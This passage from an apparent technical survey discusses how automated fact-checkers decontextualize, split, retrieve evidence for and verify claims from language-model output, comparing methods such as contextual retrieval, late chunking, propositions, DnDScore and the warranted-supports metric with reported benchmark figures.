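McCarthy had suggested something similar for a single program's beliefs. His program would store "George Bush is President" together with its reasons, such as a news report that day referring to him as President. It could ignore the reasons while working, but it would have to store reasons for any conclusion it reached. When Bush left office, the program could find the conclusions that depended on the old belief.

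Fact-checkers could trace a claim back through its sources to find where it lost its context. Suppose a news article says that France has 66.8 million people and cites an encyclopedia, which cites Insee. If Insee's report states what the figure excludes but the encyclopedia doesn't, the encyclopedia's editors dropped that context, and every article that relied on the encyclopedia may need correcting. Tracing also helps fact-checkers count independent sources, because ten articles that repeat one press release count as one source. Forethought's proposal includes looking for sources that cite each other in a circle.

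*Grounded claims, after Qian et al* (Matuschak, 2023) describes how researchers who review literature already keep this kind of record, collecting precise statements with their sources, evidence and scope. It is unclear how reliably a model can fill in these details for millions of claims. Forethought warns that errors could accumulate when models work repeatedly on each other's output. For example, if each of five steps independently keeps the right context 95% of the time, about 77% of claims reach the end with their context intact.

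A wrong field can also do more harm than a missing one. If the source excludes overseas departments, a field that reads "Population: all of France" is wrong but looks as authoritative as the correct "excludes: overseas departments", and because the field is filled in, nothing prompts a program to check the source.

### When the fields need context too

The main objection to all these systems is that someone also has to interpret the fields. "Time: 2026" could mean 1 January or the average over the year. Mayotte became an overseas department in 2011, so "excludes: overseas departments" refers to different territory before and after that change. A note explaining the field would also need interpreting, which is the regress Recanati described for background assumptions.

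In *Context as a Spurious Concept*, Hirst (1997) criticizes McCarthy's approach more broadly. He compares context to stress. A traffic jam upsets one driver and not another, so nobody can identify the causes of stress just by examining traffic jams. Similarly, almost anything can be part of a sentence's context, depending on what the speaker and listener choose to use.

One of his examples is a phrase that Ross Perot made famous while running for US president, when he said that a trade agreement would produce a "giant sucking sound" of jobs leaving for Mexico. In 1995, Jesse Jackson wrote that the giant sucking sound was young people disappearing into prisons. Readers need to know Perot's remark to understand Jackson fully, but Jackson's article didn't mention Perot, and nobody designing a database in advance would include a field for the remark.

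Hirst accepts McCarthy's method for databases like the one with engine prices, where the designers settle the assumptions beforehand, but he objects to using it for ordinary language. Claims taken from texts involve both situations. A person or a model first has to work out what Jackson meant, and no list of fields can do that for them. Once they have settled on an interpretation, they can record it much as they would a price. Hirst's objection therefore applies mainly to extracting claims, and much less to storing them.

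McCarthy accepted that there is no outermost context. The statement that p is true in context c must itself be made in another context, so one can write ist(c′, ist(c, p)) and continue forever. He thought this regress was harmless. A program works inside one outer context and steps outside it only when it needs to change an assumption, such as when it reasons about objects in a place without gravity.

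He also doubted that Quine's eternal sentences were possible, and proposed *relative decontextualization* instead. When a discussion involves several contexts, the program looks for a context above all of them and expresses everything in it, as with the shared context for engine prices. Sentences in the shared context are only "relatively eternal", because people with different assumptions might later need a still wider one.

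This suggests that a system can end the regress in practice by recording only the distinctions its users draw. Lenat chose Cyc's dimensions on similarly practical grounds. He started with more than 100 candidates, merged the most closely related ones until 12 remained, and judged them by how well they separated unrelated knowledge, not by whether they fitted a philosophical theory. He expected that some assumptions would always remain unstated. A database of national populations can likewise record only a date, a territory and whether the figure is provisional, until a user needs another distinction.

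When that happens, the developers can add a field, but it will be blank in every older record. If they add one for Mayotte, a blank could mean that Mayotte makes no difference to the claim or that nobody checked. Developers should therefore record "not applicable" and "not checked" as different values, and send the verifier back to the source when the value is "not checked".

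## Finding evidence with standalone claims

Before a verifier can judge a claim, a search has to find relevant passages, often among millions. The claim may not make clear who it is about, and the passage that would settle it may refer to that person only as "she". Rewriting the claim fixes only the first problem, so developers have also tried adding the missing context to the documents they search.

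### How a search matches a claim to a passage

A typical system prepares its documents in three steps, which Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* described in 2024:

1. The system cuts each document into units, usually of a few hundred tokens at most. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
2. An embedding model turns each unit into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
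3. The system stores the vectors in a database.

When a claim or question arrives, the same model turns it into a vector, and the database returns the units with the most similar vectors. The usual measure is cosine similarity. If q is the vector of the question and u is the vector of a unit, then:

similarity = (q · u) ÷ (length of q × length of u)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and is normally lower for texts with less in common. Many systems also search for shared words with BM25, a formula that gives rare words more weight. This helps with exact strings such as the error code "TS-999", for which an embedding model might return general pages about error codes.

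Both kinds of search can miss a passage that lacks its context. Suppose someone asks how much revenue grew at ACME Corp, an invented company, in the second quarter of 2023. The answer is in the sentence "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter", which doesn't include the company's name or the date.

Günther, Mohr and colleagues (2024), in *Late Chunking*, measured the effect on a similar sentence. It scored 0.63 for similarity to the question, while a sentence that only introduced ACME's results for that quarter scored 0.85. The right sentence still ranked second of the five in that document, but in a database of thousands of company reports, many sentences that name ACME or the quarter could rank above it. A system that reads only the top 20 results would then miss it.

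### Indexing standalone propositions

One remedy is to rewrite the whole collection as atomic, standalone claims. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) call these propositions in *Dense X Retrieval*. They had GPT-4 split about 42,000 passages into propositions, trained a smaller model on the results, and used it to split the English Wikipedia's 41 million passages into 257 million propositions, averaging 11 words each. An expert who checked 445 of them found that 3.1% did not stand alone and 1.3% were not fully supported by the original passage.

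Chen and colleagues then measured how often the top five passages contained the answer to a question. Searching by proposition instead of by passage raised the average from 34.3% to 46.3% for one embedding model and from 43.0% to 52.7% for another, neither of which had been trained on labelled questions. The gains were under three percentage points for two models that had been trained on them. Propositions helped most with people and things that Wikipedia rarely mentions, probably because a single vector represents everything in a passage, so a briefly mentioned name barely affects it.

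### Adding a note to each passage

Anthropic's method, contextual retrieval, keeps the passages and puts a short note in front of each. A language model is given the whole document and one passage, and writes 50 to 100 tokens explaining where the passage fits. For the sentence about revenue, the note gives the company's name, ACME, the quarter and the previous quarter's revenue. Both the vector search and the word search then use the note and passage together. Anthropic found that putting a general summary of the document in front of every passage helped very little, so the note has to be specific to the passage.

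Anthropic counted how many of the relevant documents were missing from the top 20 results:

| Method | Missing |
|---|---|
| Vectors of plain passages | 5.7% |
| Vectors of passages with notes | 3.7% |
| The same, plus a word search that includes the notes | 2.9% |
| The same, plus a second model that re-sorts the best 150 results | 1.9% |

Only the first improvement comes entirely from the notes. Word search and re-sorting also help passages without notes, so the notes account for only part of the total 67% reduction. Adding the notes cost about $1 per million tokens of documents in 2024.

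### Encoding the document before cutting it

*CRAwLeR* (2026), a study of legal search, distinguishes methods like Anthropic's, which add context to the text, from methods that add it to the vectors. Late chunking is one of the latter. It reverses the usual order of cutting and encoding:

1. An embedding model reads the whole document and produces a vector for each token, which reflects the text around it.
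2. The system marks where each unit begins and ends.
3. It averages the token vectors within each unit.

Late chunking embeds a whole article before splitting it into chunks, so in an article about Berlin, the vectors for "the city" also reflect the earlier mention of Berlin. In Günther and colleagues' example, this raised the similarity between "Berlin" and a sentence that begins "Its more than 3.85 million inhabitants" from 0.71 to 0.82. Late chunking needs no second model, but it doesn't change the words, so a word search for "Berlin" will still miss that sentence.

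The average gains were modest, at 1.5 to 1.9 points on a scale where ordinary methods scored about 52. The ACME example shows a possible drawback. Late chunking raised the right sentence's score from 0.63 to 0.85 and put it first, but all five sentences then scored between 0.80 and 0.85. Including the document's subject in every unit makes the document easier to find but makes the right sentence within it harder to pick out.

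### Tests on the same data

*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) compares late chunking with contextual retrieval on documents that need context. For its football test, a language model removed the subject's name from all but the first passage of each document. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are higher when the right passage ranks near the top.

| Method | Average of eight tests | Football | COVID-19 papers | Indexing time per document |
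|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain passages | 52.0 | 19.1 | 61.7 | 18 ms |
| Late chunking | 61.0 | 54.6 | 40.0 | 16 ms |
| Contextual retrieval | 72.4 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 1,891 ms |
| Late chunking with a specially trained model | 75.6 | 63.9 | 56.0 | 15 ms |

Contextual retrieval took about 120 times as long as late chunking because a language model had to write every note. The specially trained model had a better average without that delay. Its training rewarded it for distinguishing between passages in the same document, which addresses the weakness in the ACME example. The questions about COVID-19 papers mostly matched technical terms in the passages, and the added context was a distraction there.

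These tests show how much context can help when it is missing, but they don't measure how often that happens. *Reconstructing Context* (Merola and Singh, 2025) used ordinary medical documents and found almost no difference, with scores of 0.303 for plain passages, 0.309 for late chunking and 0.317 for contextual retrieval. However, it used only 50 queries, and its version of contextual retrieval also included word search and re-sorting. Late chunking can also fail badly with an unsuitable embedding model, and with one model it reduced the score from 0.246 to 0.070.

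Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, added propositions to the comparison, this time written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared the methods on two tasks, finding the right document in a collection and finding the right passage in a single book. The table gives the scores with one of four embedding models. The tasks use different scales, so scores are comparable only within the same task.

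| Unit | Collection | Collection, late chunking | One book | One book, late chunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.457 | 0.284 |
| Propositions | 0.389 | 0.479 | 0.418 | 0.346 |
| Sections that a language model divides by topic | 0.469 | 0.491 | 0.564 | 0.366 |

In searches across a collection, propositions scored lowest with all four models, 18% to 22% below paragraphs. Late chunking recovered much of the loss, which suggests that the propositions had lost useful context even though each was supposed to stand alone. For example, "Indium has atomic number 49" is a complete statement, but it doesn't show that it came from an article about the fifth row of the periodic table. In searches within a single book, late chunking lowered the score in 21 of 24 settings, probably because it made passages from the same book too similar.

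Propositions probably did so much better in 2023 because Chen and colleagues asked short factual questions, which one proposition can often answer. Some of Zhou and colleagues' tests instead require matching a whole topic or argument. In ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument, propositions scored 23% to 49% below paragraphs. In SciFact, where each query is a scientific claim to check, they ranged from slightly better than paragraphs to 6% worse. SciFact is closer to fact-checking, and its results give little reason either to avoid propositions or to take on the extra work of producing them.

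Splitting text into propositions can be slow. Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the 2023 proposition splitter on 1,000 documents from the question collection TriviaQA. It took 25 hours, while cutting the same documents into fixed-size pieces took less than a second. The splitter didn't finish within 48 hours on five of 11 datasets. Much of this delay may come from the software, since Chen and colleagues processed about 50 times as many words per hour on older chips.

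Śmigielski and colleagues also found the answer less often with propositions. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the top five propositions contained the answer for 85% of questions, compared with 96% for the top five fixed-size pieces. But five propositions contain far less text than five ordinary pieces. When Chen and colleagues gave a language model the same amount of text, up to 500 tokens, propositions led to more correct answers (41.3% versus 38.5% with their best embedding model). Which unit performs better therefore depends partly on whether a test limits the number of results or the amount of text.

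### Questions that need several facts

Searching by proposition works worst when no single fact answers the question. Chen and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the main character's name in the film *Layer Cake*. In a Wikipedia passage, the film is described as being about a criminal played by Daniel Craig, whose character is unnamed and credited as "XXXX". Searching by passage finds both facts together. Splitting the passage separates them, and the search by proposition returned a general remark about plot twists instead.

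Longer passages don't help if the facts are in different documents. To check "The engineer who inspected the Mill Lane bridge studied in Sheffield", a system may first have to find out who inspected the bridge and then search for where that person studied. Standalone propositions could make the second step easier, because they repeat the engineer's name where the original text might have "she". *PropRAG* (2025) describes a system that follows paths from one proposition to another. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 don't report separate scores for questions of this kind, so they don't show which unit works best for such questions.

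### Searching small and reading large

A unit that is easy to find can still be poor evidence, such as the claim about France's population when it omits the exclusion. A proposition may also be wrong. If the 1.3% error rate in Chen and colleagues' sample holds for their whole collection, more than three million of their propositions are not fully supported by Wikipedia.

The other remedies have similar limits. In contextual retrieval, the note in front of a passage is a model's description of the source, so a verifier shouldn't count it as evidence. Anthropic suggests distinguishing the note from the passage when a model reads them. Late chunking adds no false words, but a verifier that receives only the retrieved sentence still has to work out what "the city" refers to.

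The common compromise is to search with small units and read larger ones. Chen and colleagues did this in their main experiment. Each proposition kept a link to its passage, and each passage took the score of its best proposition:

score of a passage = highest similarity between the question and any proposition in the passage

The system then returned the passages and discarded the propositions. This raised the share of questions that a separate model answered correctly from 19.0% to 26.0% with one embedding model and from 36.0% to 38.7% with another. In the France example, the system could use a short proposition to find Insee's figure, then give the verifier the paragraph that contains the exclusion.

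Giving a model more text can't make up for a search that misses the right document. Zhou and colleagues also gave each document the score of its best unit, and searching by proposition still found fewer of the right documents. Even the larger passage may leave out needed context. Choi and colleagues found that some sentences depend on the page title, so a system should pass on at least the title and date with the passage. If all the documents fit into a model's input, developers can skip the search, as Anthropic recommended in 2024 for collections of up to about 500 pages.

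### Evidence about the wrong Maria Okafor

Search can also go wrong when a claim seems complete. Suppose a chatbot writes about Maria Okafor, the invented engineer from the bridge example, and a system extracts the claim "Maria Okafor graduated from the University of Leeds in 2009." The claim includes a full name, a university and a year. But the engineer graduated from Sheffield in 2008, and a dentist with the same name graduated from Leeds in 2009.

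The dentist's page matches the claim almost word for word. The engineer's page reads "She studied civil engineering at Sheffield and graduated in 2008." Both a vector search and a word search will probably rank the dentist's page first, and the verifier will mark a false claim as supported.

Adding the engineer's name to her own passage may not be enough, because the dentist's page would still match the university and the year. Reading the dentist's whole page doesn't help either, because nothing in the claim rules out a dentist. The claim has to identify her as "Maria Okafor, the civil engineer". The dentist's page might still rank first, but a verifier that reads all of it could determine that it is about someone else.

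Real searches make similar mistakes. When Chen and colleagues asked about the theme of Super Bowl 50, searches by passage and by sentence both returned a page about Super Bowl X, played 40 years earlier. For the question about *Layer Cake*, the search by sentence returned "The primary protagonist is Misaki Suzuhara", from a page about the Japanese comic *Angelic Layer*.

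## Checking a claim with and without its original text

Adding "the civil engineer" to the claim about Maria Okafor would have stopped the dentist's page from supporting it. Showing the verifier the chatbot's whole answer would probably have worked too, because the answer made clear that she was an engineer. A developer can have the verifier check each claim by itself, check each claim with the original text beside it, or check the whole text at once without splitting it into claims.

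A verifier with the original text can use details missing from the claim, such as the exclusion in the France sentence. But the original text may contain errors, which a model may treat as true.

### Short texts with the evidence supplied

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested in *MiniCheck* whether splitting sentences into claims improves verdicts. They used ten datasets of sentences, mostly written by language models, that people had already checked against a document. Each verifier judged every sentence whole, then judged the two to four claims that a model had split it into. When split, a sentence passed only if all of its claims did.

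Splitting the sentences raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 75.3% to 75.6%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of a verifier's success rates on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing gives 50%.) It also nearly doubled the cost of the test, from $107 to $212, and Tang and colleagues report that splitting usually multiplies the cost by two to four. Rewriting the sentences to stand alone left GPT-4's score at 75.3%, although it changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences, depending on the collection.

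Tang and colleagues suggest that the models inferred the missing context well because they were given the right document. If a document is about Okafor, "she" in the claim probably means Okafor. A real system has to find that document first, and Tang and colleagues still expect splitting and rewriting to help with the search.

Splitting can also help when it doesn't change the verdict. In one of their examples, a summary reports that airlines blame weather and labour problems they can't control, and that experts disagree. In the original interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects the one about labour. Splitting the summary gives four claims, and only the claim that experts disagree about the weather fails. A good verifier would also reject the unsplit sentence, but an editor would then have to find the mistake.

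Tang and colleagues also trained a small model, MiniCheck, to consider every part of a sentence without splitting it. For some of the training data, GPT-4 wrote documents in which each fact in a claim followed only from two sentences read together. It then wrote versions without one of those two sentences, which no longer supported the claim. MiniCheck scored 74.7%, close to GPT-4, and the whole test cost 24 cents to run. Splitting the sentences lowered its score to 73.3%.

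*FaithLens* repeats the comparison with newer verifiers on 12 tasks. GPT-4.1 did all the rewriting and splitting. The scores are macro-F1, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight.

| Verifier | Original claim | Rewritten to stand alone | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.1 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| o1 | 76.8 | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 82.0 | 82.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
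| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 86.0 | 85.9 |

Splitting raised the older models' scores by up to half a point and lowered the score of GPT-5.2, the newest and best of them, by 0.2 points. Differences this small could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's largest drop was 1.3 points, on HoVer, whose claims combine facts from as many as four Wikipedia articles. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 raised the score by ten points, about 20 times the largest gain from splitting.

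### Longer texts and separate searches

Hu and colleagues tested three ways of splitting against no splitting. In their tests, the system searched for evidence separately for each claim, as a working fact-checker would. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Text | Verifier | Not split | VeriScore's prompt | WiCE's prompt | FActScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
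| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. The table only partly supports this. AlignScore, the weakest verifier, performed close to chance with or without splitting, and GPT-4o mini gained two points with VeriScore's prompt. The number of claims also seems to matter, since FActScore's prompt produced the most claims and gave the worst result in every row except AlignScore's.

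They explain the mixed results as a trade-off. Let A be the verifier's accuracy on a text of a given complexity, r the chance that one search misleads it, R the chance that the searches for all the claims together do, and D the chance that splitting introduces an error. Then:

accuracy without splitting = A(whole text) × (1 − r)

accuracy with splitting = A(single claim) × (1 − D) × (1 − R)

As an invented example, suppose r is 5%, D is 5% and R is 15%. If a weak verifier judges 70% of whole texts and 90% of single claims correctly, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 67% to 73%. For a strong verifier that judges 88% of whole texts and 93% of single claims correctly, accuracy drops from 84% to 75%, because it gains less from simpler claims. Hu and colleagues didn't measure D and R separately.

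The formula also leaves out how the system combines its verdicts. If a text passes only when every claim does, small errors add up. A verifier that accepts 95% of true claims will accept a completely true text of five claims only 77% of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

To soften this effect, Hu and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the claims' scores, an average that gives low scores extra weight, and passed any text that scored above 0.5. But a long text can pass despite a false claim. A claim that scores 0.1 brings the mean down to 0.30 if the text has three other claims that each score 0.9, but only to 0.64 if it has 19, so only the longer text passes.

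Hu and colleagues then varied the length of the texts. When they added the preceding sentences to each Wikipedia claim, MiniCheck's accuracy without splitting fell from 80.0% to 55.5%, and splitting now did slightly better, at up to 56.5%. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because they kept the original labels, which would be wrong wherever an added sentence was unsupported.

A cleaner test took 3,000 passages of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers and had GPT-4o split each passage into a fixed number of claims. Splitting single sentences made the results worse. For longer passages, the best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences. A developer could therefore start with about one claim per sentence and split further only where a sentence mixes points that need different evidence.

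Better splitting can also recover much of the lost accuracy. Hu and colleagues had a model find and correct errors in the claims, such as missing context or needless repetition. On the ChatGPT answers, this raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy with FActScore's prompt from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its 65.3% without splitting.

### How DnDScore shows the verifier the context

A system can also split a text into claims and still show the verifier the text around each claim. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2025) designed a method for this in *DNDSCORE* because rewriting claims can spread one error to several of them. Their example is a false sentence about the film director Quentin Tarantino, who was born in 1963: "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema."

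| Claim after splitting | Verdict | Claim after rewriting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was a director. | True | Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director. | False |
| He worked in 1930s cinema. | False | Quentin Tarantino worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director. | False |
| He was highly influential in the field of directing. | True | Quentin Tarantino was highly influential in the field of directing in the 1930s. | False |

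Rewriting the claims makes it clear who "he" is, but it also copies the wrong decade into all three, so one mistake is counted three times instead of once. Rewriting the sentence before splitting it can instead inflate the score. If the rewriter adds "an American filmmaker" to every sentence, the splitter may extract that true claim each time.

DnDScore uses one call to a language model to produce both the short claims and their rewritten forms. The verifier receives the reference document, the short claim to check and the rewritten claim as context. For the first row of the table, it would decide whether "He was a director" is true, using the rewritten claim only to find out who "he" is.

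DnDScore can keep an error in the context from causing a true claim to be rejected. One generated biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera gave him another wrestler's legal name. The claim "He began his wrestling career" is true, but the rewritten version included the wrong name and failed the check. DnDScore accepted the claim. The wrong name should still lower the biography's score, but only through a claim about his name.

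Wanner and colleagues tested the method on biographies by 12 language models and on answers to questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The table gives the percentage of claims that the verifier marked as supported.

| What the verifier judged | Biographies | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The short claim alone | 35.9% | 70.4% |
| The rewritten claim alone | 47.7% | 77.9% |
| The short claim, with the rewritten one as context | 51.6% | 90.8% |

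A higher score here doesn't mean the verifier was more accurate. To check accuracy, Wanner and colleagues had people judge 100 claims whose short and rewritten versions had received different verdicts. The people agreed with the verdict on the short claim 16% of the time, with the verdict on the rewritten claim 77% of the time, and with DnDScore's verdict 76% of the time. Context helped a great deal with these claims, but DnDScore did no better than ordinary rewriting. Because the sample included only claims with conflicting verdicts, it doesn't show how accurate any of the methods is overall.

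The high scores may also come partly from the wording of the prompt. The verifier has to decide whether the short claim is true "given the following context", and the context is a longer version of the same claim. A model could respond by assuming what it should be checking. On the answers, the verifier, a small model with seven billion parameters, accepted far more claims with both versions than with either one alone. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. It would be safer to state in the prompt that the context is unchecked and serves only to identify the people, dates and things in the claim.

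The original sentence can also serve as the context. When Wanner and colleagues tested this, the share of supported claims in the biographies rose from 33.0% to 41.5%. Using the original sentence requires no rewriter and so avoids a rewriter's mistakes, but the sentence may contain the same unexplained "he" as the claim. DnDScore adds little computation, since the verifier and splitter together process only about 14% more text than with FActScore.

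### Splitting into who, what, when, where, why and how

*The Warrant Gap* tests splitting claims by the questions journalists often use to break down a story (who, what, when, where, why and how). A model picks the questions that a claim answers, searches the evidence for a passage about each answer and combines the results into a verdict. For "Okafor inspected the Mill Lane bridge on 11 March", the model would look separately for evidence about Okafor, the inspection, the bridge and the date.

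The method did badly on FEVER, a collection of short claims. People had chosen a single sentence of evidence for each claim, so the model couldn't retrieve the wrong page. The table gives accuracy in percent for three small open models.

| Method | Gemma2-9B | Qwen3-4B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | 88.7 | 88.2 | 81.7 |
| Six fixed questions | 61.1 | 64.6 | 69.0 |
| Six fixed questions, then the whole claim again | 78.7 | 84.5 | 74.7 |
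| Ordinary atomic claims | 93.3 | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| Ordinary atomic claims, each checked with the whole claim in view | 94.4 | 88.1 | 87.1 |

Gemma lost 27.6 points with the fixed questions because they left it with fragments too vague to judge. A fragment like "On 11 March" is neither true nor false without the event it refers to. Ordinary atomic claims avoid this problem because a short claim can stay whole, and each piece of a longer one is still a statement.

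The third row adds a second check, in which the model looks for a passage that supports or contradicts the whole claim. If it quotes a supporting passage, a negative verdict becomes "supported". If it quotes a contradicting passage, "supported" becomes "refuted". Otherwise the first verdict stands. This recovered 17.6 of Gemma's lost points, but judging the whole claim from the start was still ten points better.

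Two of the three models did better with ordinary atomic claims than with whole claims, so the experiment is evidence against fixed questions, not against splitting. But on claims that required evidence from several retrieved documents, the effect of atomic splitting on accuracy ranged from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 7.4.

*The Warrant Gap* keeps the six questions anyway, because they make it easy to see which document supports which part of a claim. The fixed questions may also do less harm with larger models. Qwen3-14B, the largest model tested, scored 94.0% on part of FEVER with the questions and the second check, compared with 95.1% for whole claims. On one of the collections with several documents, the questions and second check scored 79.2%, compared with 70.7% for whole claims.

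### Right verdicts that rest on the wrong evidence

Suppose Okafor did inspect the Mill Lane bridge on 11 March. One document says she inspected a bridge that day, but it refers to a different bridge. Another says an engineer inspected the Mill Lane bridge that day, but it doesn't name the engineer. A system that looks for each part separately will find support for Okafor, the bridge and the date, and mark the claim "supported". The verdict is right, but the two documents, even together, don't show that she inspected that bridge.

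This counts as a success in an accuracy score, but the next time it happens, the claim may be false. Users who follow the citations will also find that the sources don't support the claim, which defeats the purpose of grounding.

*The Warrant Gap* measures the problem with a figure called the warranted supports proportion, or WSP:

WSP = "supported" verdicts whose cited passage entails the whole claim ÷ all "supported" verdicts

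A separate model trained to recognise entailment takes the cited passage and the claim as input, and a verdict with no usable passage counts as a failure. When Llama judged whole claims on a collection about events, its accuracy was 67.4%, but its WSP was only 29.7%. On FEVER, Gemma's accuracy was 88.7%, but its WSP was 49.7%.

*The Warrant Gap* checks WSP against human labels on FEVER and a collection of scientific claims. When the entailment model approved a "supported" verdict reached with the six questions and the second check, the human label agreed 98% of the time. But the model approved only 79% of the correct verdicts, so a low WSP makes a system look worse than it is.

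WSP seems especially strict for models that judge whole claims. On FEVER, the only evidence these models had was the right sentence, yet their quotations passed the entailment test for only 62% of the correct "supported" verdicts. The failures can't have come from relying on a wrong document. The models may have quoted too little of the sentence, or the entailment model may have made a mistake. Gemma's 49.7% therefore doesn't mean that half its verdicts rested on bad evidence.

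A system that answers "supported" only when it finds the claim almost word for word would also get a WSP close to 100%, but it would reject many true claims. WSP is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

Ordinary atomic splitting improved both accuracy and WSP for Gemma on FEVER, with WSP rising from 49.7% to 68.1%. Showing the model the whole claim while it judged each piece raised accuracy slightly further but lowered WSP to 62.2%. WSP fell in 11 of 12 such comparisons because the models became more likely to answer "supported". DnDScore had a similar effect, with nearly all the verdicts it changed going from false to true. A developer who gives a verifier more context should check that it can still reject false claims.

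*The Warrant Gap* catches some bad evidence with an automatic check on the final verdict. The check withdraws "supported" when separate documents support the parts of a claim but no short passage supports the whole. This raised WSP in 10 of 12 comparisons. The check would catch the case of the two documents about the bridge, but it can't help when the search never found the right document.

### Context for political claims

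Checking a political claim often requires more background than the original speech provides. The truth of "Crime has doubled under this mayor" depends on which crimes the speaker meant and which years they compared, and the speaker may not have specified either. DeVerna and colleagues (2026) tested language models on claims that PolitiFact had already fact-checked. The models needed curated context to judge the claims reliably, even when they could reason at length and search the web.

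The context that helped came from PolitiFact's own work, so the models had to find and apply an expert's conclusion more than reach their own. That is still useful, because politicians repeat claims, but it gives less reason to expect good verdicts on claims nobody has investigated. Showing the verifier the whole speech wouldn't solve this problem, because a speech can clarify what the politician meant but can't provide outside evidence.

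### When to split and when to check whole

When a strong verifier already has the right document for a single sentence, it should judge the sentence whole. Splitting the sentence takes more compute and has raised the scores of GPT-4 and its successors by half a point at most. If the sentence fails, the system can then split it to show an editor which part is wrong. Since most sentences in a typical answer pass, this takes much less compute than splitting every sentence.

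A long answer needs splitting because a single verdict on a whole page gives little information and verifiers make more mistakes on long texts. Weaker verifiers may need shorter texts split too. The resulting claims should be ordinary statements rather than answers to a fixed list of questions. Splitting also helps when different parts of a sentence need different searches, even if the verifier later judges the whole sentence using all the evidence.

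Once a system has split an answer into claims, it should show the verifier the original text along with each claim, as OpenAI does in its own tests. The prompt should make clear that the original text explains the claim but isn't evidence for it. The verifier should quote the passage that supports its verdict, so that someone can check whether the passage supports the whole claim. If the verdicts on the separate claims disagree with the verdict on the whole sentence, a person should look at both.

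A verifier given the original sentence may approve a short claim, such as the one about France's population, that is false on its own. A system that keeps a database of checked claims should therefore either store the original sentence with each claim or check the claim again without that sentence.

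## When every claim is true and the text still misleads

After checking each claim, a system has to combine the verdicts into one for the whole text. FActScore averages them. CLATTER uses a stricter rule, under which a statement passes only if the source supports every part of it.

Suppose a chatbot's answer about a drug contains 20 claims. Nineteen are true, and one gives a dose ten times too high. Averaging scores the answer at 95%, while the strict rule fails it because one claim is false. The strict rule is clearly better here, but it would also fail the answer if the dose were right and the only mistake were the year the drug went on sale. The verifier can also mistake a true claim for a false one, so the longer an answer is, the more likely the strict rule is to fail it even if every claim is true.

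Weighting claims by how much harm they could do, as Kartáč and colleagues do for veterinary answers, avoids both problems. If the dose counts 50 times as much as each other claim, the answer with the wrong dose scores 19/69, or 28%, and the answer with the wrong year scores 99%.

But if all 20 claims are true, the answer gets a perfect score under all of these rules, even if it misleads readers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the research it covers that guarantees that splitting a claim preserves truth.

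### What a speaker implies without saying

The philosopher Paul Grice used the word *implicature* for what a speaker conveys without actually saying it. Choi and colleagues give an example in which Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup. Suppose Jon replies, "Their best result was reaching the final." Susan will conclude that Croatia has never won, by reasoning roughly like this:

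1. Jon is trying to answer my question and to tell me enough.
2. A team that wins a final has also reached it, so his words don't strictly rule out a win.
3. If Croatia had won, he would have said so.
4. So Croatia has never won.

In Choi and colleagues' full version, Jon adds that Croatia lost the final 4–2. That leaves less to implicature, because a team whose best result is losing a final can't have won one.

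Decontextualization only has to preserve truth conditions, so implicatures can disappear. The Croatia example loses little because the words "best result" stay in the sentence, but more is lost when the implicature depends on the question being answered. If someone asks "Is the Mill Lane bridge safe?" and a council officer replies "Maria Okafor inspected it yesterday", the officer implies that she found it safe. The standalone claim is that Maria Okafor inspected the Mill Lane bridge on 11 March 2026, which would be true even if she had found a crack and told the council to close the bridge.

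Choi and colleagues suggest that decontextualizing a sentence could be a useful step towards working out its implicatures. In the bridge example, that would work only if the system had also kept the question.

Another implicature is the order of events that "and" suggests. The word often suggests a cause as well. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) discusses a report that John fought with Marilyn and decided to leave her. Readers will probably assume that the fight contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, both halves of the report are true but the report is misleading.

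Even a logically valid inference can mislead. If tariffs for France will rise by 10%, it follows that tariffs for France or some other European countries will rise by 10%. But readers of the second statement will think that other countries might be affected, which the first statement doesn't support.

Chan and colleagues propose a remedy they call *claim expansion*. A language model lists what readers would probably infer from a claim, the system checks each inference, and the claim's score depends on how many are true. For the officer's reply, the list should include "Okafor found the bridge safe". Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may invent inferences no reader would draw. Their score is another average, so one dangerous false inference among ten would lower it by only 10%.

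### True events in a false order

A writer can also mislead by rearranging events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. If a summary puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, although every event took place.

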